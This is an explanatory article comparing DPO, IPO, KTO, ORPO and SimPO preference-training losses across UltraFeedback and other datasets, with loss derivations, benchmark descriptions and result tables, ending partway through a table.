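# Do rankings of DPO variants hold on preference datasets other than UltraFeedback?

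## What are DPO and its variants, and how are they ranked?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI model has marked the better answer. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and it soon became widely used because it was simple and stable.

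Other researchers then proposed changes to DPO's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Four of these variants are Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). They were not all first tested on the same data. IPO's first experiments were toy problems with no language model, KTO's began with a mixture of three human-feedback datasets, and ORPO's and SimPO's best-known models were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset that the AI model GPT-4 labelled. Later comparisons have also relied heavily on UltraFeedback, so their rankings may reflect the dataset rather than the methods.

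### Preference pairs, reference models and PPO

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. They then keep a frozen copy of the resulting SFT model, called the reference model, to measure how far later training moves the model from it. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model.

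The older way to train a language model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x, y). They use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between their scores. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts probability towards the responses that score well. PPO keeps these shifts small by clipping the ratio between a response's new and old probability in the objective, so that an update gains nothing by pushing the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO is an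 online method, because the model learns from responses it generates during training. It also takes a lot of computation, since it involves several models and a great deal of text generation. DPO and the four variants are offline methods, which in their standard form use only responses collected beforehand.

### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as PPO, which is to find the model that maximises

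average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the model's own responses, and it grows as the model drifts from the reference. The constant β sets the price of drifting. A known result gives the best possible model for any reward function:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model is thus the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive, so the formula cannot serve directly. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

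r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is β times a quantity m, the margin:

m = log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The margin records how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The model's implied probability that the chosen response is the better of the two is σ(βm), and fitting this to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

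L_DPO = −log σ(βm)

DPO uses no separate reward model and generates no text during training. At the start the model equals its reference, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The gradient weights each pair in proportion to σ(−βm), which is one half at the start and shrinks as the margin grows, but never reaches zero. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used β = 0.1 in *Zephyr*, a report on a chat model with 7 billion parameters. At that setting, a pair with a margin of 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 150, still has a weight of 0.38, and a pair with a margin of 20 has a weight of 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

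### What the variants change

**IPO.** Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that DPO's penalty for drifting can lose its grip. Suppose that everyone prefers one response to another. The Bradley-Terry model can express certainty only through an infinite gap in reward, and the best model under an infinite gap gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large β is. Real preferences are rarely so unanimous, but small samples make them look unanimous. If four people in five would prefer a response and the dataset records one judgement, the data show a preference of 100%. IPO therefore replaces the logistic curve with a squared distance to a fixed target:

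L_IPO = (m − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ in IPO plays the same role as β in DPO. A larger τ means a smaller target margin and a model closer to its reference. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. Training stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches the target, and reduces the margin if it overshoots. In the simplest example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, two responses start out equally likely and one is always preferred. DPO drives the probability of the preferred response to 1 whatever the value of β, while IPO with τ = 1 settles at 0.62.

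That demonstration is clear, but it covers only problems with two to four possible responses, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left language models to future work. The fixed target also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target adds a constant, 1/(2τ), to the reference model's own preference between the two responses. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than that constant, a model with zero IPO loss on the pair still favours the rejected response. Notation differs between papers: Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ in both the DPO and IPO losses, while Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues write β in both in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026).

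**KTO.** Comparisons are scarce and expensive to collect, whereas simple approval or disapproval of a single response is plentiful. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for the plentiful kind. They took its form from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For a single response, let s be log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the amount by which training has raised its log-probability. The loss is then

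L_KTO = λ_D − λ_D · σ(β(s − z₀)) for a response labelled good

L_KTO = λ_U − λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − s)) for a response labelled bad

λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, let a developer give good and bad examples different weight in the loss. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the model and its reference model, estimated with little compute by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same small batch. If the model raises the probability of good responses indiscriminately, z₀ also rises and the loss does not improve, so the model has to learn what makes a response good.

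To run KTO on a preference dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues split n pairs into 2n examples, labelling every chosen response good and every rejected one bad. They call this a naive assumption, and it is, because the rejected response in a pair may still be decent. In a comparison on UltraFeedback, KTO and DPO therefore train on the same texts but with slightly different information. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no single loss of this family is best everywhere and that the choice should depend on the setting, so on their view it would be unsurprising if the ranking changed with the dataset.

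**ORPO.** Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, looked for the fault one stage earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between dialogue responses. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes above it, because imitation teaches the general style of an answer and contains no penalty for bad ones. ORPO adds the penalty to the imitation stage itself. Let P(y|x) be the response's probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), averaged geometrically over its length, and let the odds of y be P/(1 − P). Then

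L_ORPO = −log P(y_w|x) − λ · log σ(log [odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)])

The first term of the loss is supervised training on the chosen response. The second raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight λ that Hong and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. The loss needs no reference model and no prior SFT stage, which saves memory and a training run.

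When a study compares ORPO trained in one pass from a base model with DPO trained from an SFT model, it changes both the loss and the training pipeline, which makes the results harder to interpret. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two effects by giving ORPO its own SFT stage and a scaling constant β like DPO's.

**SimPO.** DPO's margin compares the model with its reference, but at the time of use there is no reference model, and the model writes whatever it finds probable by itself. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that this mismatch has visible effects. In only about half of the pairs that DPO had trained on did the model give the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Their loss works on that average directly:

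L_SimPO = −log σ(β · [a(y_w) − a(y_l)] − γ)

Here a(y) is log π(y|x) divided by the number of tokens in y. The division is necessary because each additional token lowers the total log-probability. Without it, long responses would be at a disadvantage, and training would push the model to inflate their probabilities to compensate. The constant γ is a target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's. Unlike with IPO's target, overshooting is not penalized. γ only shifts the logistic curve, so training keeps widening the gap beyond γ, but with a progressively weaker push.

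SimPO's β is on a different scale from DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5. This β is far above the 0.1 common for DPO because SimPO compares per-token averages, which differ much less than totals over whole responses. SimPO's loss also has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied training data to limit drift, and they report that it stays small.

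Gorbatovski and colleagues also divide these losses into pairwise and pointwise ones. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise because each depends on the difference between the chosen and the rejected response. A pointwise loss makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, independently of the gap between them. KTO is pointwise by that definition.

### How UltraFeedback came about

In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. These included 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, 10,000 each from the instruction datasets Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, a broad selection of language tasks from FLAN, and two smaller sets on truthfulness. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B, and collected one response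 from each. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for its scores. Tunstall and colleagues turned these scores into pairs by taking the response with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They picked the rejected response at random, rather than always using the lowest-scoring one, to add variety and make the task harder. These pairs are the usual form of the dataset, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 61,100 for training and 2,000 for testing.

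Several features of this recipe could affect a ranking of methods, and another preference dataset could easily differ on all of them. The responses come from models other than the one being trained. One AI judge supplied every label. The rejected response was picked at random, so some pairs are lopsided and others nearly tied. Averaging four scores into one verdict favors some values over others when they conflict. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the original verdict 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but one trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance.

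The name "UltraFeedback" also covers different sets of training data, so two studies can both report results "on UltraFeedback" after training on entirely different responses with labels from different judges. Hong and colleagues trained one of their two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on a cleaned version of the dataset. In half of their experiments, Meng and colleagues kept only the prompts. They used the model to be trained to generate five new responses to each prompt, then used PairRM, a small ranking model, to select the best and the worst.

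### The benchmarks

Once trained, the models have to sit the same examinations, and four benchmarks recur in this literature.

- AlpacaEval 2 puts 805 instructions to a model and reports how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers its answer to one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote.
- Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built from questions that users had typed into the public voting site Chatbot Arena, has 500 demanding and mostly technical prompts and measures wins against an older GPT-4.
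- MT-Bench poses 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up, and a GPT-4 judge rates the answers from 1 to 10.
- GSM8K, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems with definite answers, so it needs no judge of style.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models used as judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. But AI judges are biased toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. To correct for this, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's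 preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero then gives a length-controlled win rate, which is the win rate the regression implies for answers of equal length. With this correction, the same two instructions produced win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. Most studies of DPO variants that use AlpacaEval 2 now report the length-controlled win rate. The correction reduces the effect of length but does not eliminate it, so length can still affect comparisons between methods that produce answers of very different lengths.

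A study's evaluation suite is its set of benchmarks and the weight given to each. The same trained models can rank differently on a suite of chat benchmarks scored by AI judges than on a suite of mathematics problems.

### What it means for a ranking to hold

A ranking lists methods from best to worst by their score on one evaluation suite, after training on one preference dataset from one starting model. To compare two rankings of the same methods, take every pair of methods and check whether both rankings put them in the same order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exact reversal. (It has nothing to do with the τ in IPO's loss.)

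Suppose that four methods finish in the order A, B, C, D on one dataset. Four methods make six pairs, and a second dataset might give any of these results:

| Order on the second dataset | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau | Is A still first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A, B, D, C | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| A, D, C, B | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
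| D, C, B, A | 0 | 6 | −1 | No |

"The ranking holds" can mean at least three things, and the table already separates two of them. The first is that the top method stays on top, which is what matters to someone choosing a method. This can be true even when all the methods below it are reordered, as in A, D, C, B, where tau is 0. The second is that the whole order stays the same, which would have to be true to support a theory of why some losses work better than others. Tau measures this, but it gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top, so tau can be 0.67 whether or not the winner changes.

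With so few methods, a high tau is also weaker evidence than it appears. Four methods can finish in 24 possible orders, and 4 of those have a tau of at least 0.67 with any given ranking, so a random order would agree that closely one time in six. With five methods, a random order would reach a tau of 0.8 one time in 24. The same method would rank first on both datasets by chance one time in four with four methods and one time in five with five. Agreement between one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence, and agreement across many pairs is much stronger.

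The remaining claim is that the gaps between methods are large enough to matter. Neither the winner's name nor tau can test this, because both are the same whether a method leads by a tenth of a point or by ten points. Li and colleagues criticise rank correlations for this reason and propose first measuring how well a benchmark separates models, using the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 well-known models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2 with length control 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. Those models came from many developers and differed widely in ability. DPO variants trained from one SFT model on one dataset are likely to be much closer together, so the benchmarks would probably separate a smaller share of their pairs.

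One of Hong and colleagues' ORPO models scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, against 10.99% for Zephyr, a DPO model built on the same base model. The standard error of each score is nearly a full point, so a different draw of instructions could easily put DPO first. That swap would count as a rank reversal even though neither method had changed. Li and colleagues' measure of agreement between two benchmarks accounts for this uncertainty. It gives a pair of models 1 if both benchmarks separate them with confidence and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them with confidence but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate them. The same rule would work for two preference datasets, and under it a reversal between two practically tied methods is not evidence that the dataset matters.

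## What order do the variants take on UltraFeedback, and is it stable there?

When models are trained on UltraFeedback, SimPO usually ranks first and DPO second on chat benchmarks scored by AI judges. IPO, KTO and ORPO rank below them, in an order that depends on the starting model. On benchmarks with definite answers, SimPO loses its lead, often to KTO or ORPO. Most of this evidence dates from 2024, and nearly all of it comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

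### The SimPO comparison

The best-known ranking comes from the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO. Meng and colleagues trained two model families, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in two setups each. In the Base setups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, a dataset of example conversations, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback itself. In the Instruct setups, they started from chat models released by Mistral and Meta and trained them on their own responses to UltraFeedback's prompts, labelled by PairRM.

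The Instruct setups therefore share only prompts with the original UltraFeedback dataset, which makes their pairs a second kind of preference data. They also start from much stronger models, so a difference between Base and Instruct results could come from the data or the starting model.

Within each setup, every method started from the same model, including ORPO, which scored better with an SFT stage than without one. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

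| Method | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 44.7 / 33.8 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
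| Starting model | 8.4 / 1.3 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.0 / 22.3 |

SimPO scores highest of these five in all eight columns. As Meng and colleagues note, DPO comes second in all four setups on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of IPO, KTO and ORPO, each of which was proposed as an improvement on DPO or an alternative to it. Of the four other methods they tested, only Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which drops DPO's reference model and adds a supervised term, ever beat SimPO on either benchmark. Starting from Mistral-Instruct, CPO scored 22.6 on Arena-Hard, against SimPO's 21.0. Its answers there were about 50% longer, and the Arena-Hard win rate has no correction for length.

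The people who ran this comparison also invented the method that won it. They did tune the learning rate and each method's own hyperparameters, and a later section examines whether that was enough. Even so, researchers have long used the released models as baselines. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) generated new answers from them and had GPT-4.1 judge those answers.

### Reversals between Mistral and Llama-3

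Below second place, the two Base setups give opposite orders on AlpacaEval 2. With Mistral, the order is ORPO (14.7), KTO (13.1), IPO (11.8). With Llama-3, it is IPO (14.4), KTO (14.2), ORPO (12.2). Both setups use the same data, prompts and judge, so changing the base model is enough to reverse the order.

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much, though. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1 point for each win rate in the Base setups. With errors of that size on both scores, a gap must reach nearly 3 points before the sampling of test questions becomes an unlikely explanation. KTO trails IPO by only 0.2 points on Llama-3, which is effectively a tie, and leads ORPO there by 2.0. Its gaps to its neighbors on Mistral are 1.6 and 1.3 points, so its rank between ORPO and IPO tells us almost nothing. ORPO's 2.9-point lead over IPO on Mistral is just about large enough,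 while IPO's 2.2-point lead over ORPO on Llama-3 is not. The 5.1-point swing between the two models is harder to attribute to the questions, so ORPO probably did do better relative to IPO on Mistral than on Llama-3.

The gap between DPO and ORPO also varies by model, although their order doesn't change. DPO leads by 0.4 points on Mistral-Base and by 6.0 on Llama-3-Base. Counting reversals misses this difference, but anyone choosing between the two methods would care about it more than about the three-way change in order described below.

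On Arena-Hard, IPO beats both KTO and ORPO with either base model, so the AlpacaEval reversal does not appear there. With Llama-3, IPO also scores higher than DPO, 17.8 to 15.9, although their confidence intervals overlap.

The best-supported reversal in the paper is between the two Instruct setups. On Arena-Hard, ORPO beats DPO by 20.8 to 16.3 when training starts from Mistral-Instruct, with 95% intervals of 19.1 to 22.5 and 15.2 to 18.0. DPO beats ORPO by 32.6 to 25.8 when training starts from Llama-3-Instruct, and those intervals don't overlap either. Length does not explain the Mistral result, because the two models' answers are almost equally long. The reversal is a real disagreement under the strict rule from the previous section, which counts only pairs that both comparisons separate with confidence. Both setups used the same prompts and the same recipe for making pairs, although each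 model wrote its own responses.

### New labels and a second research group

In July 2024 Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data. They replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and trained every method again. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, then followed nearly the same recipe independently. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, let ArmoRM pick the best and worst, and trained for one pass over the data, as Meng and colleagues had. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

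| Method | Meng and colleagues, PairRM labels | Meng and colleagues, ArmoRM labels | Zhao and colleagues, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 34.8 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 35.6 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 22.9 |

The top two methods keep their places in all three columns. With new labels on the same responses, KTO goes from 4.6 points ahead of ORPO to 4.0 points behind. A better judge helps some losses far more than others, with IPO gaining 11.2 points and KTO only 1.0. With the relabelled data, IPO and SimPO are nearly level on Arena-Hard, at 36.6 and 36.5. Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between algorithms shrink as the starting model and the data improve. The DPO and IPO results fit that conclusion, but KTO fell further behind SimPO on AlpacaEval 2.

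The two research groups' scores for the same method differ by more than most methods differ from each other. Zhao and colleagues' scores are 10 points lower for DPO and 15 points lower for ORPO, which leaves ORPO no better than the model it started from. Both groups rank SimPO above DPO and DPO above ORPO, but SimPO's lead over DPO is 5.5 points in one group's results and 10.0 in the other's.

That lead narrowed when Zhao and colleagues trained for three passes and adjusted the settings further. DPO rose to 43.7, while SimPO barely changed, at 48.4. They also had a second judge, Llama-3-70B, score the same answers. With that judge, SimPO led by only 60.9 to 60.1 on length-controlled win rate, and DPO led by 58.2 to 56.5 on raw win rate. So even the most stable part of the ranking, SimPO above DPO, can depend on the length of training, the judge and whether the win rate is controlled for length.

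### Same training data, different benchmarks

Of the chat benchmarks, MT-Bench gives the weakest evidence for any order, because the variants' scores are so close. In the SimPO comparison, IPO gets the highest score from the GPT-4 judge in both Instruct setups and SimPO ties for the lowest, but only 0.2 or 0.3 points on a ten-point scale separate them, and Meng and colleagues suspect that such differences are random. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) also reports close scores. Across four instruction-tuned models, the five methods' averages run from 8.78 for KTO to 9.05 for DPO, with SimPO at 8.98.

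Benchmarks with definite answers change the order much more. Meng and colleagues also ran their models on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a suite of six tests covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and grade-school mathematics. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the four setups and used the leaderboard's newer, harder version. That version includes IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit formatting instructions, and tests of multistep reasoning, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The table gives the average on the older suite, then on the newer one.

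| Method | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 59.3 / 26.4 | 63.4 / 34.7 | 65.6 / 33.7 | 65.3 / 37.8 |
| DPO | 59.2 / 26.8 | 63.5 / 33.9 | 65.9 / 34.2 | 65.9 / 38.2 |
| IPO | 59.1 / 26.5 | 59.5 / 34.4 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 65.4 / 38.2 |
| KTO | 63.4 / 28.6 | 63.7 / 34.8 | 65.8 / 34.0 | 66.3 / 37.3 |
| ORPO | 62.8 / 31.6 | 65.3 / 34.5 | 64.4 / 32.6 | 66.9 / 37.3 |
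| Starting model | 57.3 / 25.4 | 62.3 / 31.9 | 65.5 / 34.9 | 66.9 / 38.6 |

SimPO does not rank first in any of these columns. On the older suite, KTO and ORPO take the top two places in three of the four setups. In the Llama-3-Instruct setup, the older suite's ranking is almost the reverse of the chat ranking, with ORPO first and SimPO last.

The order is less clear on the newer suite. Liu and colleagues write that ORPO has the highest average in both Base setups, but their table supports this only for Mistral. For Llama-3-Base, KTO and SimPO are slightly ahead of ORPO, and an older method, SLiC-HF, is ahead of all of them at 35.1. The five methods in the table are within 0.9 points of one another there, so their order means little. In the two Instruct setups, none of the five beats the model it started from, so the ranking shows which methods lowered its score least.

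ORPO's large lead on Mistral-Base comes mostly from one test, IFEval, where it scores 28.4, against 12.9 for KTO and about 11 for DPO and SimPO. Without IFEval, ORPO's lead over KTO shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.4. The Mistral SFT model scores 3.4 on IFEval, while the Llama-3 model fine-tuned on the same conversations scores 29.0, so the gap may come from something specific to the Mistral model or to how the test was run.

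GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, accounts for much of the spread on the older suite. With Llama-3-Base, the SFT model scored 46.3 before preference training. After it, the scores were ORPO 50.0, KTO 39.0, DPO 38.7, SimPO 31.5 and IPO 22.7, so every method except ORPO made the model worse at arithmetic. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's better result to the supervised term in its loss.

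Two further experiments support that explanation and suggest why the two suites give different results. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO in the relabelled Llama-3-Instruct setup, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1. When Zhao and colleagues added a supervised term to a length-normalized form of DPO, with the same starting model and nearly the same data, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 44.3 to 39.9. It seems that adding a supervised term can help on mathematics and hurt on chat. If so, more precise measurement would not resolve the suites' conflicting results on ORPO.

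*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports a more general version of this split. AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy.

### With and without supervised fine-tuning

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO from three starting points: an SFT model, the pretrained model with no SFT, and Mistral's released instruct model. All four methods used the same learning rate and β, without per-method tuning. The evaluation used MT-Bench and 12 benchmarks that measure accuracy.

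Their conclusion is that KTO consistently beats the others. On the average of the 12 accuracy benchmarks, weighted equally, that is right:

| Method | From the SFT model | From the pretrained model | From the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 62.9 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| IPO | 61.1 | 63.9 | 66.0 |
| CPO | 60.8 | 63.7 | 64.2 |

The order is the same with and without SFT, and the only change from the instruct model is that IPO edges past DPO by a tenth of a point. (The paper prints a reasoning average of 65.64 for DPO from the SFT model, which would put it last, but this is a misprint. The seven scores behind it average 68.29, second to KTO.)

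The averages hide large movements on single tests. On GSM8K, IPO ranks second of the four methods when training starts from the SFT model (31.3), but last by a wide margin when it starts from the pretrained model (19.9). KTO leads in both cases (34.7 and 42.2). Skipping SFT raises DPO's GSM8K score from 30.6 to 36.0. On MT-Bench, however, DPO and IPO fall below the plain SFT model when SFT is skipped, while KTO and CPO roughly match it. When training starts from the instruct model, CPO leads on GSM8K, DPO on truthfulness and IPO on MT-Bench. The paper's text ranks KTO first on MT-Bench, but its scores are 7.60 for IPO and 7.51 for KTO.

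Saeidi and colleagues' first scenario closely resembles Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base setup, so the two can be compared on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. In both, KTO ranks first and IPO ranks above DPO. But CPO, the fourth method they share, ranks second in Meng and colleagues' runs, with 33.1, and last in Saeidi and colleagues', with 27.9. DPO also lowered the score from 28.1 to 21.8 in Meng and colleagues' runs but raised it from 26.8 to 30.6 in Saeidi and colleagues'.

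### Length-normalized DPO and PPO

Before choosing a training recipe for the Tulu 3 family of open models, the developers compared DPO, SimPO, PPO and length-normalized DPO (*Tulu 3*, 2024). Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length in tokens, so it averages over tokens as SimPO does but keeps DPO's reference model. All the runs used UltraFeedback and started from an early Tulu 3 SFT model. For PPO, the developers trained the reward model on UltraFeedback and reused its prompts. The scores are averages over a broad suite of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and safety tests, and AlpacaEval is only one of them.

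| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |

Here SimPO scores at least 2.3 points below DPO and is worse than no preference training. Both SimPO runs used settings from Meng and colleagues, so poorly chosen settings don't obviously explain the result. One run used β = 2 and γ = 1, their values for Llama-3-Base, and the other used β = 10 and γ = 3, their values for the relabelled Instruct data. The result is consistent with the academic suites above, where SimPO's advantage in chat also disappeared.

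*Tulu 3* reports that length-normalized DPO works best, and its developers adopted it. But they ran length-normalized DPO six times and DPO only once, so comparing the best scores favors length-normalized DPO. The six runs differed only in learning rate, β and the number of passes over the data, yet their scores vary by up to 10.5 points and average 54.1, which is lower than DPO's single score. Zhao and colleagues provide some independent support for the choice, having found that length normalization raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 41.9 to 44.3. Still, the *Tulu 3* table is weak evidence for a ranking of the four methods. A later comparison of PPO with DPO in the same report, on a different preference mix, found the two close, with PPO slightly lower.

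### How much the order moves before the dataset changes

The Kendall's tau values below measure these shifts on a common scale for the five methods in the SimPO comparison and its repetitions. Tied scores count as neither agreement nor reversal. All the prompts come from UltraFeedback.

| What changes | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Mistral to Llama-3, same setup and chat benchmark | 0 to 0.6 |
| Base to Instruct, same model family and chat benchmark | 0.2 to 1 |
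| PairRM to ArmoRM labels, on AlpacaEval 2 | 0.8 |
| One research group to another, on AlpacaEval 2 | 0.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 to Arena-Hard | 0.5 to 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 to either Open LLM Leaderboard | −0.8 to 0.4 |

Many of the swaps are between near-ties, so the table overstates how much the methods' real merits change. It is still the right baseline for experiments on other datasets, because their rankings contain near-ties too. If the order on a new preference dataset has a tau of 0.5 with the UltraFeedback order, the ranking has changed no more than it does when Llama-3 replaces Mistral. A study that changes the benchmarks along with the dataset could find a negative tau even if the dataset made no difference. SimPO or DPO losing its place on AlpacaEval 2 would stand out, because with the standard GPT-4 judge they always finished first and second among the five methods in these comparisons.

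## Does the order survive on other dialogue and summarisation data?

Only part of the order survives on other dialogue and summarisation data. DPO stays near the top and usually beats KTO, as it does on chat benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. SimPO's lead over DPO mostly disappears. Depending on the task, IPO can finish first or do no better than the model it started from. The evidence is much thinner than for UltraFeedback. Each study covers a different subset of the methods, and only one, on emotional-support conversations, includes all five.

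### Human preferences over summaries and dialogue

The largest comparison is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which reports testing 17 methods in more than 3,500 training runs. The methods included DPO, IPO and KTO, but not SimPO or ORPO. Every run started from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, already fine-tuned for the task.

Spangher and colleagues used two human-labelled datasets in three settings. TL;DR contains about 96,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 112,000 training pairs. In the first two settings, one for each dataset, a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the training signal. The third used TL;DR with a rules-based reward that combines a length penalty with ROUGE, a measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

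Each method had the same tuning budget in each setting: three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of one parameter specific to the method, or 27 combinations. Spangher and colleagues chose these values after long discussions with the methods' inventors. They then measured how often each method's best model beat its own starting model on 200 prompts, according to two Gemma reward models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. These are the win rates in percent for the three methods that also appear in the UltraFeedback rankings:

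| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH-RLHF, 2B judge | HH-RLHF, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
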